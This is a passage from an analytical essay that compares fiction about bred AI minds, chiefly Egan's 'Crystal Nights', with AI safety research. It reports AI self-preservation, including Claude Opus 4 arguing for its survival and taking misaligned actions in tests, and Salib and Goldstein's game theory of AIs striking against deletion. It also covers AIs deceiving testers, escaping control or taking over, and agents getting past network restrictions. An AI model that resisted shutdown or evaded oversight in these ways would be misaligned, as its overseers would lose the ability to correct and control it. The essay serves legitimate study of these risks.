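Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection: variation, resemblance between generations, and differences in how fast each kind spreads. None of these requires genes, and he thinks AI systems plainly meet all three. AI systems vary because companies want different agents for different jobs. New models resemble old ones because companies build on them, or at least reuse the same designs and data. Products spread at different rates because users keep some and drop others, as they dropped the web browser Internet Explorer for Chrome.

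Meeting the conditions shows that selection happens, but not what it favours. Hendrycks calls the behaviour it favours "selfish" in the biologist's sense, meaning that it spreads an individual's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the individual intends anything. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense because their mother is then ready to mate with him sooner.

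Hendrycks's equivalents for AI are less dramatic. In one, a company has two agents that do the same office job. It could switch one off in a minute, but the other has become part of the payroll, the calendar and a dozen daily routines. When the company next cuts costs, it drops the agent that is easy to remove, and the other survives as the basis for next year's version, though nobody asked for an agent that is hard to remove. Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to agents that only seem useful and to agents that gather influence. He also expects an agent told not to get caught breaking the law to outperform one told never to break it, because it has more options.

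Good intentions at one company don't help much on this view, since a less careful rival will build the agents that spread. Hendrycks thinks developers have been giving up transparency in exchange for performance for years. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess by playing against itself and soon became strong enough to beat Deep Blue easily, but people couldn't follow how it chose its moves. He acknowledges that companies and governments could prevent the competition if they coordinated on an unprecedented scale.

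One objection is that people do the choosing here, and they would presumably choose obedient machines. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich develop this objection in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They argue that when people with foresight decide what multiplies, the process is more like domestication than evolution in the wild, and that even a ruthless market needn't favour selfish traits. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

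Their reply works well for traits that customers notice and dislike. A firm will get rid of an assistant that insults people. But it may never notice that an assistant has become hard to replace, and if it does, it may take that as a sign of quality.

### The arithmetic of a correlated trait

Daniel has no customers, and he controls reproduction completely for as long as he wants to. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels call this a "breeder" scenario. They contrast it with an "ecosystem" scenario, in which programs multiply in the open and nobody imposes the test.

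Thousands of years of breeding have made farm animals easier to control, but the three don't expect the same to happen with AI, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Farmers selected for traits, such as a thicker fleece, that didn't affect people's control over the animals' breeding. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and a cleverer system is better able to deceive people and escape their control.

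Controllability would then be a correlated trait, one that changes only because of its link to the trait under selection. Breeders have a standard formula for such changes, which Douglas Falconer and Trudy Mackay give in their textbook *Introduction to Quantitative Genetics*. If the breeder selects for trait x, then for some other trait y:

change in y per generation = i × h_x × h_y × r × σ_y

- i is the intensity of selection: how far the chosen parents stand above the population's average for x, in standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures spread. In a typical bell-shaped population, about two-thirds of individuals lie within one standard deviation of the average.)
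- h_x is the square root of the heritability of x, which is the share of the variation in x that comes from inherited differences that parents pass on.
- h_y is the square root of the heritability of y.
- r is the genetic correlation between the traits, from −1 to +1. It is negative if the genes that raise x tend to lower y.
- σ_y is the standard deviation of y, which puts the answer into y's own units.

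In an invented population, x is ability and y is gratitude. The breeder lets only the most able fifth reproduce, which makes i about 1.4. Inherited differences account for about half the variation in each trait, so h_x and h_y are both about 0.7. The genetic correlation is a fairly mild −0.3, and gratitude is scaled so that σ_y is 1. Average gratitude then changes by 1.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 × (−0.3) × 1, or about −0.21 standard deviations, each generation, while average ability rises by about 0.69.

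After ten generations, if nothing else changes, gratitude has fallen by about two standard deviations, so the average individual is less grateful than about 98 per cent of the founders were. The breeder never selected against gratitude and may never have measured it.

The formula assumes that many genes of small effect influence each trait, that the breeder selects on ability alone, that living conditions stay the same, and that the heritabilities and the correlation hold steady. But selection uses up variation and shifts the correlation, so breeders trust the formula for a few generations and treat its predictions for around ten as rough guesses. This seriously limits the formula's use for AI if Hendrycks is right that many generations could one day pass in a few minutes.

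It also assumes ordinary inheritance, but phites sculpt their own infants, partly by copying each other's bodies, and AI systems play a growing part in designing the next generation of AI. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) adapts biologists' mathematics of evolution to this situation, in which people control the measure of fitness but the programs design their successors.

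Genetics doesn't require r to be negative. With r = +0.3, gratitude would rise by 0.21 a generation, which would please Daniel. If Julie means that brilliance reduces gratitude, she is guessing at the sign of r for minds that don't exist yet.

A negative r wouldn't ruin the plan if the breeder could measure gratitude. Suppose he ranks the candidates by their ability plus 0.3 times their gratitude, and the two scores are uncorrelated in the population because differences in upbringing happen to mask the genetic link. Gratitude then stays exactly steady, and ability still rises by about 0.60 standard deviations a generation, compared with 0.69 before. Many breeders would gladly give up about an eighth of their progress to keep gratitude from falling.

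The hardest part of breeding for a trait is measuring it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that any evaluation of increasingly complex AI systems will be "phenotypic". Testers can see how a system behaves but may miss a rare catastrophic failure. A breeder who rewards displays of gratitude will get better displays. Whether he also gets more gratitude depends on how strongly the two are correlated, and the correlation may weaken as the creatures get cleverer.

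### The Russian foxes

Breeders have successfully selected for friendliness itself. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox farmed for fur, at the Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk. Lyudmila Trut, who worked with him and continued the experiment after his death in 1985, described it in *American Scientist* in 1999.

Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female foxes, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. An experimenter tested each pup from the age of one month by offering it food by hand and trying to stroke it. When the foxes were seven or eight months old, the staff sorted them into classes, from those that fled or bit to those that wagged their tails and whined. Only about 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females bred. The staff didn't train the foxes and kept their contact with people short,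 so that any change would come from inheritance.

By the sixth generation, some fox pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, so the team had to add a new top class, the "domesticated elite". Its share of pups rose from 18 per cent in the tenth generation to 35 per cent in the twentieth. By 1999, after 30 to 35 generations and some 45,000 foxes, it had reached 70 to 80 per cent.

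Trut estimated that about 35 per cent of the variation in how the foxes responded to the experimenter was genetic. For a trait under direct selection, the breeder's formula reduces to i × h² × σ, which is selection intensity times heritability times the trait's standard deviation. With selection this strict, it gives a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations a generation, which explains how quickly the foxes changed.

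The staff selected the foxes for behaviour alone, but Trut also reported white patches, floppy ears, curled tails and, later, shorter legs. Within about twelve generations, stress hormones in the foxes' blood fell to little more than half the level in a comparison group. Brian Hare and colleagues reported in *Current Biology* in 2005 that pups from the tame line followed a person's gestures to hidden food about as well as dog puppies did, and better than fox pups from an unselected line, although nobody had bred them for this skill. This bears on Julie's trade-off because tameness and ability rose together in this one respect, though pups with no fear of people may simply pay more attention to them.

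In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Kathryn Lord and colleagues questioned whether the supposed side effects came from Belyaev's experiment. They traced his stock to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the nineteenth century. They also found records of tame foxes and white patches from decades before the experiment. Some of the traits were probably present in the founders, and chance or inbreeding could have made them more common in a small colony.

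This criticism weakens the evidence for correlated traits more than it weakens the evidence that people can breed for tameness. Trut had acknowledged that farm foxes were tamer than wild ones to begin with, but that doesn't explain why the elite class kept growing for forty years.

### Whether tameness would survive a rise in ability

So Daniel had some reason to be confident that he could select for gratitude. But the foxes weren't being bred for intelligence at the same time, and a fox that came up to the experimenter's hand couldn't have known that foxes that bit weren't allowed to breed. A creature that can plan might behave well because it knows that behaving badly would keep it from breeding.

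The foxes also gained nothing by escaping, because a fox that got out of its cage dropped out of the breeding programme. A program that copies itself to an outside machine, by contrast, goes on multiplying there. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect any imperfect control over reproduction to select most strongly for whatever evades it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry agrees that much depends on who controls reproduction, but thinks AI is further from breeding on its own than Müller and colleagues suggest. In their reply, they point to systems that have already copied themselves without anyone explicitly asking them to.

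Dogs are a more familiar success than the foxes, and the blog post *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* uses them to reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It argues that AI training resembles breeding more than natural selection, because people choose what to reward. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted.

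The post's author is less sure what a superintelligent dog would do. It might love its owners as much as ever and still replace them with better ones, who would play with it and care for it more devotedly than any human could. People bred dogs to behave well in homes and fields where people were in charge, so the dogs' good behaviour is little evidence of what they would do with the power to redesign their owners.

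Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, is more hopeful about breeding, although he thinks powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely turn out that way across the whole present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly ones carefully continued the breeding, he thinks it would plausibly fail only at a level very far beyond current human abilities.

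This is a judgment rather than a result, and it depends on the breeders getting cleverer along with the population. Christiano's breeders do, because they come from it, but Daniel doesn't. He tells Primo that he has no way to boost his own brain, and by then he can't understand what the cleverest Phites say to each other.

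## The view that makers lose control because they mistreat what they make

In answers to readers first posted in March 2007, Egan says his biggest regret about *Permutation City* is how uncritically it treated the idea of letting intelligent life evolve in the Autoverse. Billions of creatures that can feel would have to live, struggle and die for microbes to evolve into minds. Anyone who did this, he writes, would have to be "utterly morally bankrupt". He doesn't think we have the right to put others through it just because our own ancestors went through the same thing.

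He accepts engineers breeding simple programs for simple jobs, but he objects to breeding, assessing and killing sentient programs by the million, which he thinks people might soon try in earnest. If the first AI were made that way, he adds, "it would have every right to despise its creators".

Egan's remark suggests that makers may lose control because they wrong their creatures, who then turn away from them. This explanation has little to do with aims the maker didn't choose. It implies that a maker who wants the creatures' cooperation should start by treating them decently. Egan makes no prediction, however, and creatures can have a right to despise their maker without planning to harm him.

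### Daniel's excuses

Egan's "Crystal Nights" appeared about a year later, and in it Julie makes much the same objection before the breeding begins. Daniel points out that she is glad to exist in spite of what her ancestors endured. She agrees, but says that nobody inflicted that suffering on purpose and that humans couldn't have come into existence any other way. Daniel can't use either excuse. He would be choosing the suffering, and Julie thinks patient researchers could create a mind without it, which she would prefer even if it took them a thousand years.

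Daniel promises to be as kind as possible, but he is kind to the Phites only when it doesn't slow the project. While starvation is driving them to develop language, he notices the cruelty and thinks of altering their bodies so that hunger kills them sooner. Lucien points out that a shorter period of hunger would reduce the chances of success, and Daniel leaves their bodies as they are. Even after he stops the Phites from dying, he keeps food scarce enough that they have to go on inventing.

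When Primo learns who Daniel is, he soon asks whether Daniel could have saved his parents, and whether he could bring back everyone who died before them. Daniel can restore the parents once there is a bigger computer, but he kept no record of the earliest generations. Primo then suggests that if Daniel couldn't get the right machine in his lifetime, his grandchildren could have done the work. Julie made a similar point about the thousand years, but Primo has lived with the results of Daniel's hurry.

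Daniel tells both of them that he is in a race and has to act now. After the Phites have gone, Lucien says the war Daniel was racing to win was a fantasy, and it turns out that Lucien worked on the project for the money. If Lucien is right, hundreds of millions of tribes starved for nothing. Daniel doesn't consider this. In hospital he counts up his gifts to Primo but leaves out the famines and the missing children, so it isn't surprising that he is soon ready to start again.

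Readers have mostly taken the Phites' side. In *BSFA nominee*, a round-up of opinion on the story in Vector, the British Science Fiction Association's journal, the reviewer Karen Burnham says we can't help but cheer when they get away. A commenter, Abigail, was unmoved because the story gives no argument for its assumption that the Phites can suffer. She wrote that animals need pain and pleasure to guide their behavior, whereas a program can simply compare scores. Others replied that the Phites evolved in a simulated biology, as humans did in a real one, and could have evolved feelings the same way.

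The reply seems fair for the Phites, but it doesn't help much with today's AI systems, which have no such history and which nobody can reliably test for feelings. An argument that makers should treat AI well for their own safety would be much more useful if it worked whether or not the AI feels anything.

### Why both sides might strike first

Salib and Goldstein make an argument of this kind in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). Peter Salib teaches law at the University of Houston and Simon Goldstein teaches philosophy at the University of Hong Kong. They consider only how an AI system would act if it pursued its goals rationally, and set aside whether it is conscious.

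Their argument is about AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can plan around what others will do, and hold "moderate power". People can't reliably control such a system, but it can't be sure of defeating them.

Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. A system whose goals overlap with the owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less than a replacement with 80 per cent overlap, so the owner has good reason to delete or retrain it. Either would end the system's chance of achieving its own goals, so it has a reason to resist. If it resists, the police and the courts will side with the owner.

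A limited strike is dangerous for either side. An AI that killed one executive to avoid being switched off would still face everyone else, and people who disabled an AI only temporarily would have to deal with it again. So a side that strikes at all has reason to make sure the other can never strike back. Salib and Goldstein count shutdown and retraining as strikes by people, since for the system they have the same effect as an attack.

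They treat people and AIs as two players in a game and give each player an invented payoff for each outcome. A higher number means that the player gets more of what it wants.

| What happens | Payoffs under present law | Payoffs once AIs can make enforceable contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Both strike | AIs 1,000, people 1,000 | AIs 1,000, people 1,000 |
| Only the AIs strike | AIs 5,000, people 0 | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
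| Only people strike | AIs 0, people 5,000 | AIs 0, people 5,000 |
| Neither strikes | AIs 3,000, people 3,000 | Over 5,000 each, built up over many trades |

Under present law, the AIs do better by striking, whatever they expect people to do. If they expect people to strike, they get 1,000 by striking too and nothing by holding back. If they expect people to hold back, they get 5,000 by striking and only 3,000 by holding back too. People face the same choice, so both sides strike and end up with 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leads to a result that is worse for both. A promise not to strike wouldn't help, because whoever made it would still do better by breaking it.

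Threatening the AIs with punishment wouldn't help either, since they already expect people to delete them.

### Why mercy isn't enough

Salib and Goldstein think that promising not to delete AIs or change their goals without their consent would probably fail to keep people safe if AIs had no other rights.

In one example, owners may still make an AI work for them at all hours but may no longer destroy it. An AI that submits now gets 1,500 instead of nothing, while people get 3,500 instead of 5,000. Fighting would bring the AI only 1,000, so it does better to submit, and there is a kind of peace. But if a successful one-sided attack had been worth 3,999 rather than 5,000, no protection of this kind could have produced that peace. The AIs would need at least 1,000 to make submission worthwhile, and people would then get less than the 3,000 they could have by leaving the AIs alone.

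The AIs would also have reason to doubt that the protections would last, because people would have to give something up to keep them and could repeal them. This doubt would grow if the AIs were becoming more powerful, since people would then be tempted to attack them while they still could.

The model also implies, oddly, that people would be less safe if they became kinder and stopped exploiting the AIs altogether, because the AIs could then get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by keeping the peace. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that decent treatment will earn goodwill, though the result comes from a model that leaves goodwill out.

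When Daniel stops the Phites from dying, he gives them a protection of this sort. He won't kill them, but they must still work towards his ends, and they cannot hold him to his decision.

### How trade is supposed to help

Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or their property. Companies already have rights like these, although they aren't human and pursue their own interests. The proposal doesn't include the right to vote.

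A contract between people and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, because a breach might leave no court to enforce it. But a court could enforce a small bargain, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side. A party that took the goods and gave nothing in return would get 5 without a court but only 2 with one. Since 2 is less than the 3 from trading fairly, both sides keep their word when there is a court.

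A successful attack gains 5,000 but can happen only once, while each side gains 3 from every trade. After 1,667 trades, each has earned more than 5,000 and can go on trading. The gains from trade are the only change in the table, and they make peace the best outcome for both sides. Peace still isn't certain, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack, so each has to believe that the other will hold back. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, to show that they intend to keep the peace.

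Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make it plausible that trade could also reduce conflict between people and AIs, but the groups studied had similar abilities and needs, which may not be true of people and AIs.

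The calculation also depends heavily on how likely trade is to continue. Salib and Goldstein leave out the possibility that an AI might value future trades less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade has more than about a 1-in-1,667 chance of being the last, an AI can expect to earn less than 5,000 from trading, however long it intends to continue. Bigger gains from each trade would reduce this problem, but an AI would still need a lot of confidence that people won't change the law.

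Trade also requires people to have something to sell, and Salib and Goldstein think people might for a long time, even if AIs become better at every task. If an AI's time is extremely valuable, it can gain by paying people to do less important work, much as a surgeon might pay someone to do the filing. They concede that this stops working if AIs run short of something that people need to stay alive, such as energy. An AI powerful enough to defeat people at almost no loss to itself would also have no reason to trade, and in that case they expect people to die whether or not AIs have rights.

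The rights might even help a moderately powerful AI get rich enough to become that powerful. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein suggest banning AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, and perhaps building a system that could cripple the world's production of advanced chips in an emergency. They expect AIs to take such rules seriously only once they have property and contracts to lose.

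Daniel could have struck a bargain with the Phites, because they wanted children and he wanted to be immortal. Instead he offers Primo rewards that depend on a machine nobody has built, and no court could make him keep his word. Even if he was sincere, delay would have been a problem, because the Phites think a million times faster than he does and experience one of his days as about 2,700 years. Once they can work on matter in the outside world, they no longer need what he offers.

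### Proposals from 2026

Several papers published in 2026 develop this idea. One of them, *Against Coercion*, proposes a Synthetic Social Contract under which an AI would own its weights and the computing power it needs to exist. Nobody could take these away, as with a person's right to bodily integrity. The paper argues that even a superintelligent AI would have reasons to keep to the contract, including the protection it would give AIs from one another. It leaves open which systems would qualify and how to count individuals that can copy themselves.

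*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) addresses the worry that such rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous AI. It argues that courts routinely balance one party's rights against another's, and that existing law would allow an off-switch as long as the AI received due process. This is reassuring for people, but it restores some of the insecurity that the rights were meant to remove. An AI that expects to lose in court is in much the same position as one without rights, so a lot would depend on whether it trusted the court.

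### Retired AI models

No government or company has given an AI the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, but Anthropic has started to give safety as a reason for treating its models well. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of every Claude model it releases for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences the model has about future models, though it didn't promise to act on them.

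Anthropic's first reason is that some Claude models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival, especially if its replacement didn't share its values. It strongly preferred to use ethical means, but took "concerning" misaligned actions when the scenario offered no ethical options. Anthropic says part of the answer is to train models to take retirement better, and part is to make retirement less alarming. It calls the possible harm to the models themselves its most speculative reason.

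The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (2025), welcomed these steps and said they went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. In Salib and Goldstein's terms, the steps are mostly protections from harm, and a model cannot enforce them. Anthropic said it was also exploring ways to give past models some means of pursuing their own interests, which would be closer to what Salib and Goldstein propose.

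Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model said in its interview that it would like to go on sharing its reflections, so the company gave it a blog. Staff review and post its weekly essays but don't edit them. Paying users can still talk to the model. Anthropic makes no similar promise for other models. Its notice to customers, *Model deprecations*, says that it regularly retires older models and that requests to them then fail.

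The Decoder reports that critics find it increasingly hard to tell philosophical caution from marketing in cases like this. A blog is good publicity, but the safety reason depends on whether models that expect better treatment behave better when they face replacement, not on the company's sincerity. Anthropic hasn't reported that its commitments have had this effect.

*Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) reports that newer models do seem to mind retirement less, based on data gathered by the research group Anima Labs. Starlight suspects that the models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer, Anthropic, in ways that damage them. A less troubling explanation is that training has taught them to take retirement calmly, as Anthropic intended. Neither explanation shows that the models trust the company more, and a model that had learned to hide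 its aversion would give the same answers.

### Treatment and outcome in the four works

If makers lose control because of cruelty, the worst-treated creatures in the stories should be the most dangerous.

| Created minds | How people treated them | What the created minds did |
|---|---|---|
| Neoterics | Kidder killed them in great numbers, including half a tribe for one small act of disobedience | Obeyed him, and begged for orders when his messages stopped |
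| Phites | Daniel starved and deleted them, then ended births | Left with the computers and took no revenge |
| Lambertians | The Elysians let them evolve and then left them alone | Brought Elysium down by explaining their world without it |
| Thronglets | Lump killed scores of them for fun; Cameron cherished them for decades | Apparently merged with human minds everywhere |

The Neoterics are the clearest counterexample, because terror makes them more obedient. Kidder treats his creatures worse than the other makers treat theirs, yet he has the least trouble with them. A defender of the mistreatment view could say that the Neoterics' descendants may yet take revenge, but the story doesn't show this.

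The Phites fit this view better, because Daniel loses control by ending their births. But they leave because they want children, and they would probably still have left even if he had blocked that wish gently and with regret.

The Lambertians are an odd case for this view. Egan's regret is about them, and by his later standard the Elysians did them a terrible wrong by letting them evolve through three billion years of struggle and death. But that wrong plays no part in the fall of Elysium, because the Lambertians don't believe anyone made them and so can't hold it against anyone.

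Cameron's years of kindness to the Thronglets didn't keep everyone else safe. It is hard to say whether his devotion or Lump's cruelty mattered more to them. A peaceful merger would be a strange way to avenge the cruelty, but if they acted out of gratitude to Cameron, they still altered billions of people who had never harmed or helped them.

### Conflict without a grievance

These cases point to the main objection, that two parties can come into conflict without either having wronged the other. Soares warns that people could die as a side effect of an AI's plans, which involves no grievance, and Salib and Goldstein accept that the danger they describe doesn't depend on one either.

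*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) presents a similar game with no grievance in it. People either trust a highly capable AI or try to shut it down first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. The result depends on a quantity, Δ, that is positive when the AI expects to gain more by fighting than by cooperating. Trust and cooperation can last if Δ is below zero; otherwise, the only stable outcome is conflict. Δ could be positive or negative whether or not the AI has a grievance.

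Proponents of the mistreatment view can reply that how people treat an AI helps determine Δ. An AI that expects its owner to delete it no matter what it does gains nothing from cooperating, whereas one with property and contracts has something to lose. Buyers and sellers also have conflicting aims, but they seldom fight, because each does better if the other stays in business.

This is a good reply, but it shifts the view from past mistreatment to how the AI expects people to treat it. Past wrongs count only as evidence about that. A forgiving AI would still have reason to fight if it expected deletion, and good prospects would give even a bitter AI reason to keep the peace. The reply also fails for an AI so powerful that it would risk nothing by fighting. Whether such an AI would seek power even if nobody had wronged it is a separate question.

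*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) keeps more of the original idea. It cites research showing that players' choices are influenced by fairness and reciprocity as well as by self-interest, and argues that stable cooperation between people and AI would need both. It says that AI systems are currently supposed to serve human goals while people ignore theirs. The systems have no reason to believe that people are looking after their welfare, and no way to respond if people break a bargain. But the research is about human players. A model trained on human writing might care about fairness in the same way, or it might only have learned to talk as though it did.

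The moral argument doesn't depend on any of this. If the Phites could suffer, Daniel wronged them, and he would have wronged them just as much if they had stayed and made him immortal. Julie turned down the job without predicting that they would escape.

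## The view that the stories misdescribe how AI is built and how it could fail

Daniel breeds the Phites from simple creatures that know nothing, whereas AI companies start with a vast amount of human writing. In the first stage, pretraining, they train a model to predict that writing one small piece at a time, and by the end it can continue a legal contract or a love letter. In post-training, they turn the model into an assistant by showing it good answers and rewarding it for giving them.

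Critics of the comparison can point out that the argument that bred minds develop goals of their own relies heavily on human evolution. It is much weaker if AI training differs from evolution in relevant ways.

### Why Pope thinks evolution is the wrong comparison

Quintin Pope's essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) argues that human evolution gives no reason to expect what Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, called the sharp left turn. This is the idea that AI systems might suddenly become capable across many fields at once, while the methods that had kept them aligned stopped working. People who expect this often point out that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce human brains, and that human abilities then exploded in a tiny fraction of that time. Pope's essay won first prize in a contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

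Pope thinks the explosion had a specific cause. Animals learn all their lives, but when a generation dies, what it learned is lost and only its genes carry over. This is a huge loss, because learning is much faster than evolution. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one.

Humans began to pass some of their learning on through culture. Pope calculates that even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. So human abilities could grow rapidly without any sudden improvement in human brains.

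AI developers spend most of their computing power on training one large model, and what it learns stays in its weights. They would waste learning as evolution did if they instead trained millions of models, deleted each one, and used the results only to make a small change to the next design. Pope doubts that all the tuning of GPT-4's design used as much computing power as its final training run. On his account, AI could not make a billionfold gain just by keeping learning that was previously thrown away.

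To get a leap like the human one for the same reasons, a developer would have to create a learner whose own rewards left out what people care about, give it billions of times more power to improve than the process supervising it, and then let it run unsupervised. Pope compares this to a carmaker using landmines as hubcaps.

Daniel does nearly all of this. The Phites learn from rewards that evolution gave them, they think a million times faster than he does, and he restarts their world after losing the ability to read their language. He even ends death, which removes the waste Pope describes, where knowledge is lost when its holder dies. If Pope is right, "Crystal Nights" is fairly realistic about what could happen to someone who bred minds this way, but is of little use for understanding companies that build AI differently.

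Pope also rejects the lesson that others draw from ice cream and sucralose, because it treats modern people as ancestral people who have moved to new surroundings. Nobody alive today grew up among those ancestors, and each brain learns afresh from the world around it. Pope thinks ancient and modern people are more like two models trained on different data than one model that behaves differently after training. His objection doesn't apply to the agent that ignored the coin, because that was a single trained model in a changed game.

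He does think AI could improve very fast through either of two feedback loops, in which AI systems do AI research or gather and refine their own training data. The second worries him more, because models get their values mainly from their data, and repeated rounds of training on AI output could shift those values away from human ones. But he expects either process to be less abrupt than the human case and to allow time for experiments, and he expects most alignment methods to keep working.

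### What his critics say

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* uses a thought experiment to test the claim in Pope's title. If human abilities had grown steadily over millions of years and people consciously devoted themselves to spreading their genes, that would have been reassuring about AI, so the actual history should be at least a little worrying. This seems right, though it doesn't establish how much the history should count.

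The response also questions Pope's list of conditions. It argues that a learner can get out of control without being billions of times more powerful than its supervisor, as long as it is better at the things that matter, and that it makes no difference whether anyone created the learner deliberately.

The most serious disagreement is about the two feedback loops, which Pope treats as unlike the human leap. The response argues that they closely resemble it, because an AI system that helps train its successors does much what people did when they began teaching their children. Many copies of a system that could do a human researcher's job at a computer's speed might accelerate progress by orders of magnitude. Even if this took several years, it would be abrupt compared with the thousands of years that farming societies lasted.

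The biology is also more complicated than Pope's outline. Young animals of many species copy their parents, so some of what animals learn already outlives them, and nobody knows exactly what started human culture.

In the discussion under *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the researcher Steven Byrnes argued that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. AlphaZero also kept improving the longer it played against itself. He contrasted both with the language models of 2023, which had no comparable way to keep improving their own weights. Byrnes later reviewed the dispute in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, where he agreed that human evolution isn't a great analogy for AI but still treated this kind of open-ended learning as central.

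Other writers think the analogy fails because evolution produced what it selected for. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that human intelligence has enormously increased the human population. If clever species usually lost interest in reproducing, we might expect to find ruined cities built by intelligent dinosaurs that died out. *The evolution argument sucks* adds that a stronger drive to reproduce in the distant past might have left fewer people alive in 2026, because other traits also help offspring survive. These are good points about the past, but the response to Pope notes that as culture changes faster, more people live in cultures that are very bad at reproducing, so evolution's success with humans may not last.

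### Programs that rewrite themselves

Pope's contrast was simpler in 2023 than it is now. Since 2025, researchers have built coding agents that rewrite their own programs, test the variants and build on the ones that do well, which is selection much as Daniel practised it. But the language model inside such an agent usually stays the same, so new variants still start with what it learned from human writing.

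Each version of these agents inherits its predecessor's code, so they don't have the bottleneck that Pope blames for the human leap. But they are an early form of the first feedback loop that he thinks could cause very fast progress. In the comments on *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, one optimist who expects abilities to grow smoothly concedes that self-improvement, especially with no human involved, "could blow up this argument".

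Reward has also become a larger part of ordinary training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) says that AI companies are rapidly expanding the range of tasks on which they reward models for results, and warns that safety training based on ordinary chat may no longer be enough. This weakens the contrast with breeding, although even a model given a great deal of reward training starts out far more familiar with people than a Phite ever becomes.

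### A different setting

The stories also put their minds in surroundings unlike those of present AI systems.

| | In the stories | Present AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Where they operate | A sealed world with few routes out | Phones, homes and offices, often with internet access |
| What the population consists of | Mostly distinct individuals, with their own relationships and opinions | Many copies of a few models; copies of the same model share the same weights |
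| Who makes them | One person or a small group | Several competing companies, some of which let anyone download their models |
| How people might lose control | Usually a single break | A single break, or slow dependence as people hand over more decisions |
| What they know about human culture | Little or nothing at first | Much of what people have written, including stories about AI |

The sealed world in these stories has some basis in practice. Companies train and test models in closed systems before releasing them, and the OpenAI agents that got past network restrictions in the summer of 2026 did so in that setting. But a model in wide use can affect people without escaping. A company that watched only for an escape could miss harm its product was doing with its customers' permission.

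The Phites disagree about whether to improve their brains, and Daniel can look for one who might work for him. Copies of an AI model, by contrast, have the same underlying tendencies, though they may behave differently if they have different instructions or memories. A company can therefore study a fault in one copy and correct it in all of them, but until it does, every copy has the fault.

When several companies are building AI, no single one can stop the work, as the creators in these stories usually can. Ritman and Cameron have no competitors, and Kidder could have stopped his experiment whenever he liked. Daniel is the most like a modern AI company, because he restarts Sapphire partly out of fear that rivals will overtake him. If one company today froze its best model for six months, as Daniel does with Sapphire, the others could carry on.

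In the stories, a reader can usually point to the decision that ended the maker's control. Gradual disempowerment might involve no such decision. Many organisations could each make a sensible decision to rely a little more on AI, and people might discover only later that they could no longer do without it. Someone who had learned about loss of control from these stories might overlook this process while waiting for a sudden disaster.

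The difference in culture affects how well creators and the minds they create understand each other. The Lambertians have no reason to suspect that the Elysians exist, and Daniel's linguists can't decipher the improved Phites' language. A language model learns human languages first, and its training text covers kindness, fraud and the company that made it. This should make it easier to explain to a model what people want, but it could also make the model better at deceiving them.

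### What a plot can prove

Even a story with an accurate setting would be poor evidence about what is likely to happen. Yudkowsky has long made this point, even though he is confident that advanced AI would kill everyone. According to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, he coined that title phrase in a 2003 talk. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complains that when he brings up advanced AI, people usually mention the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

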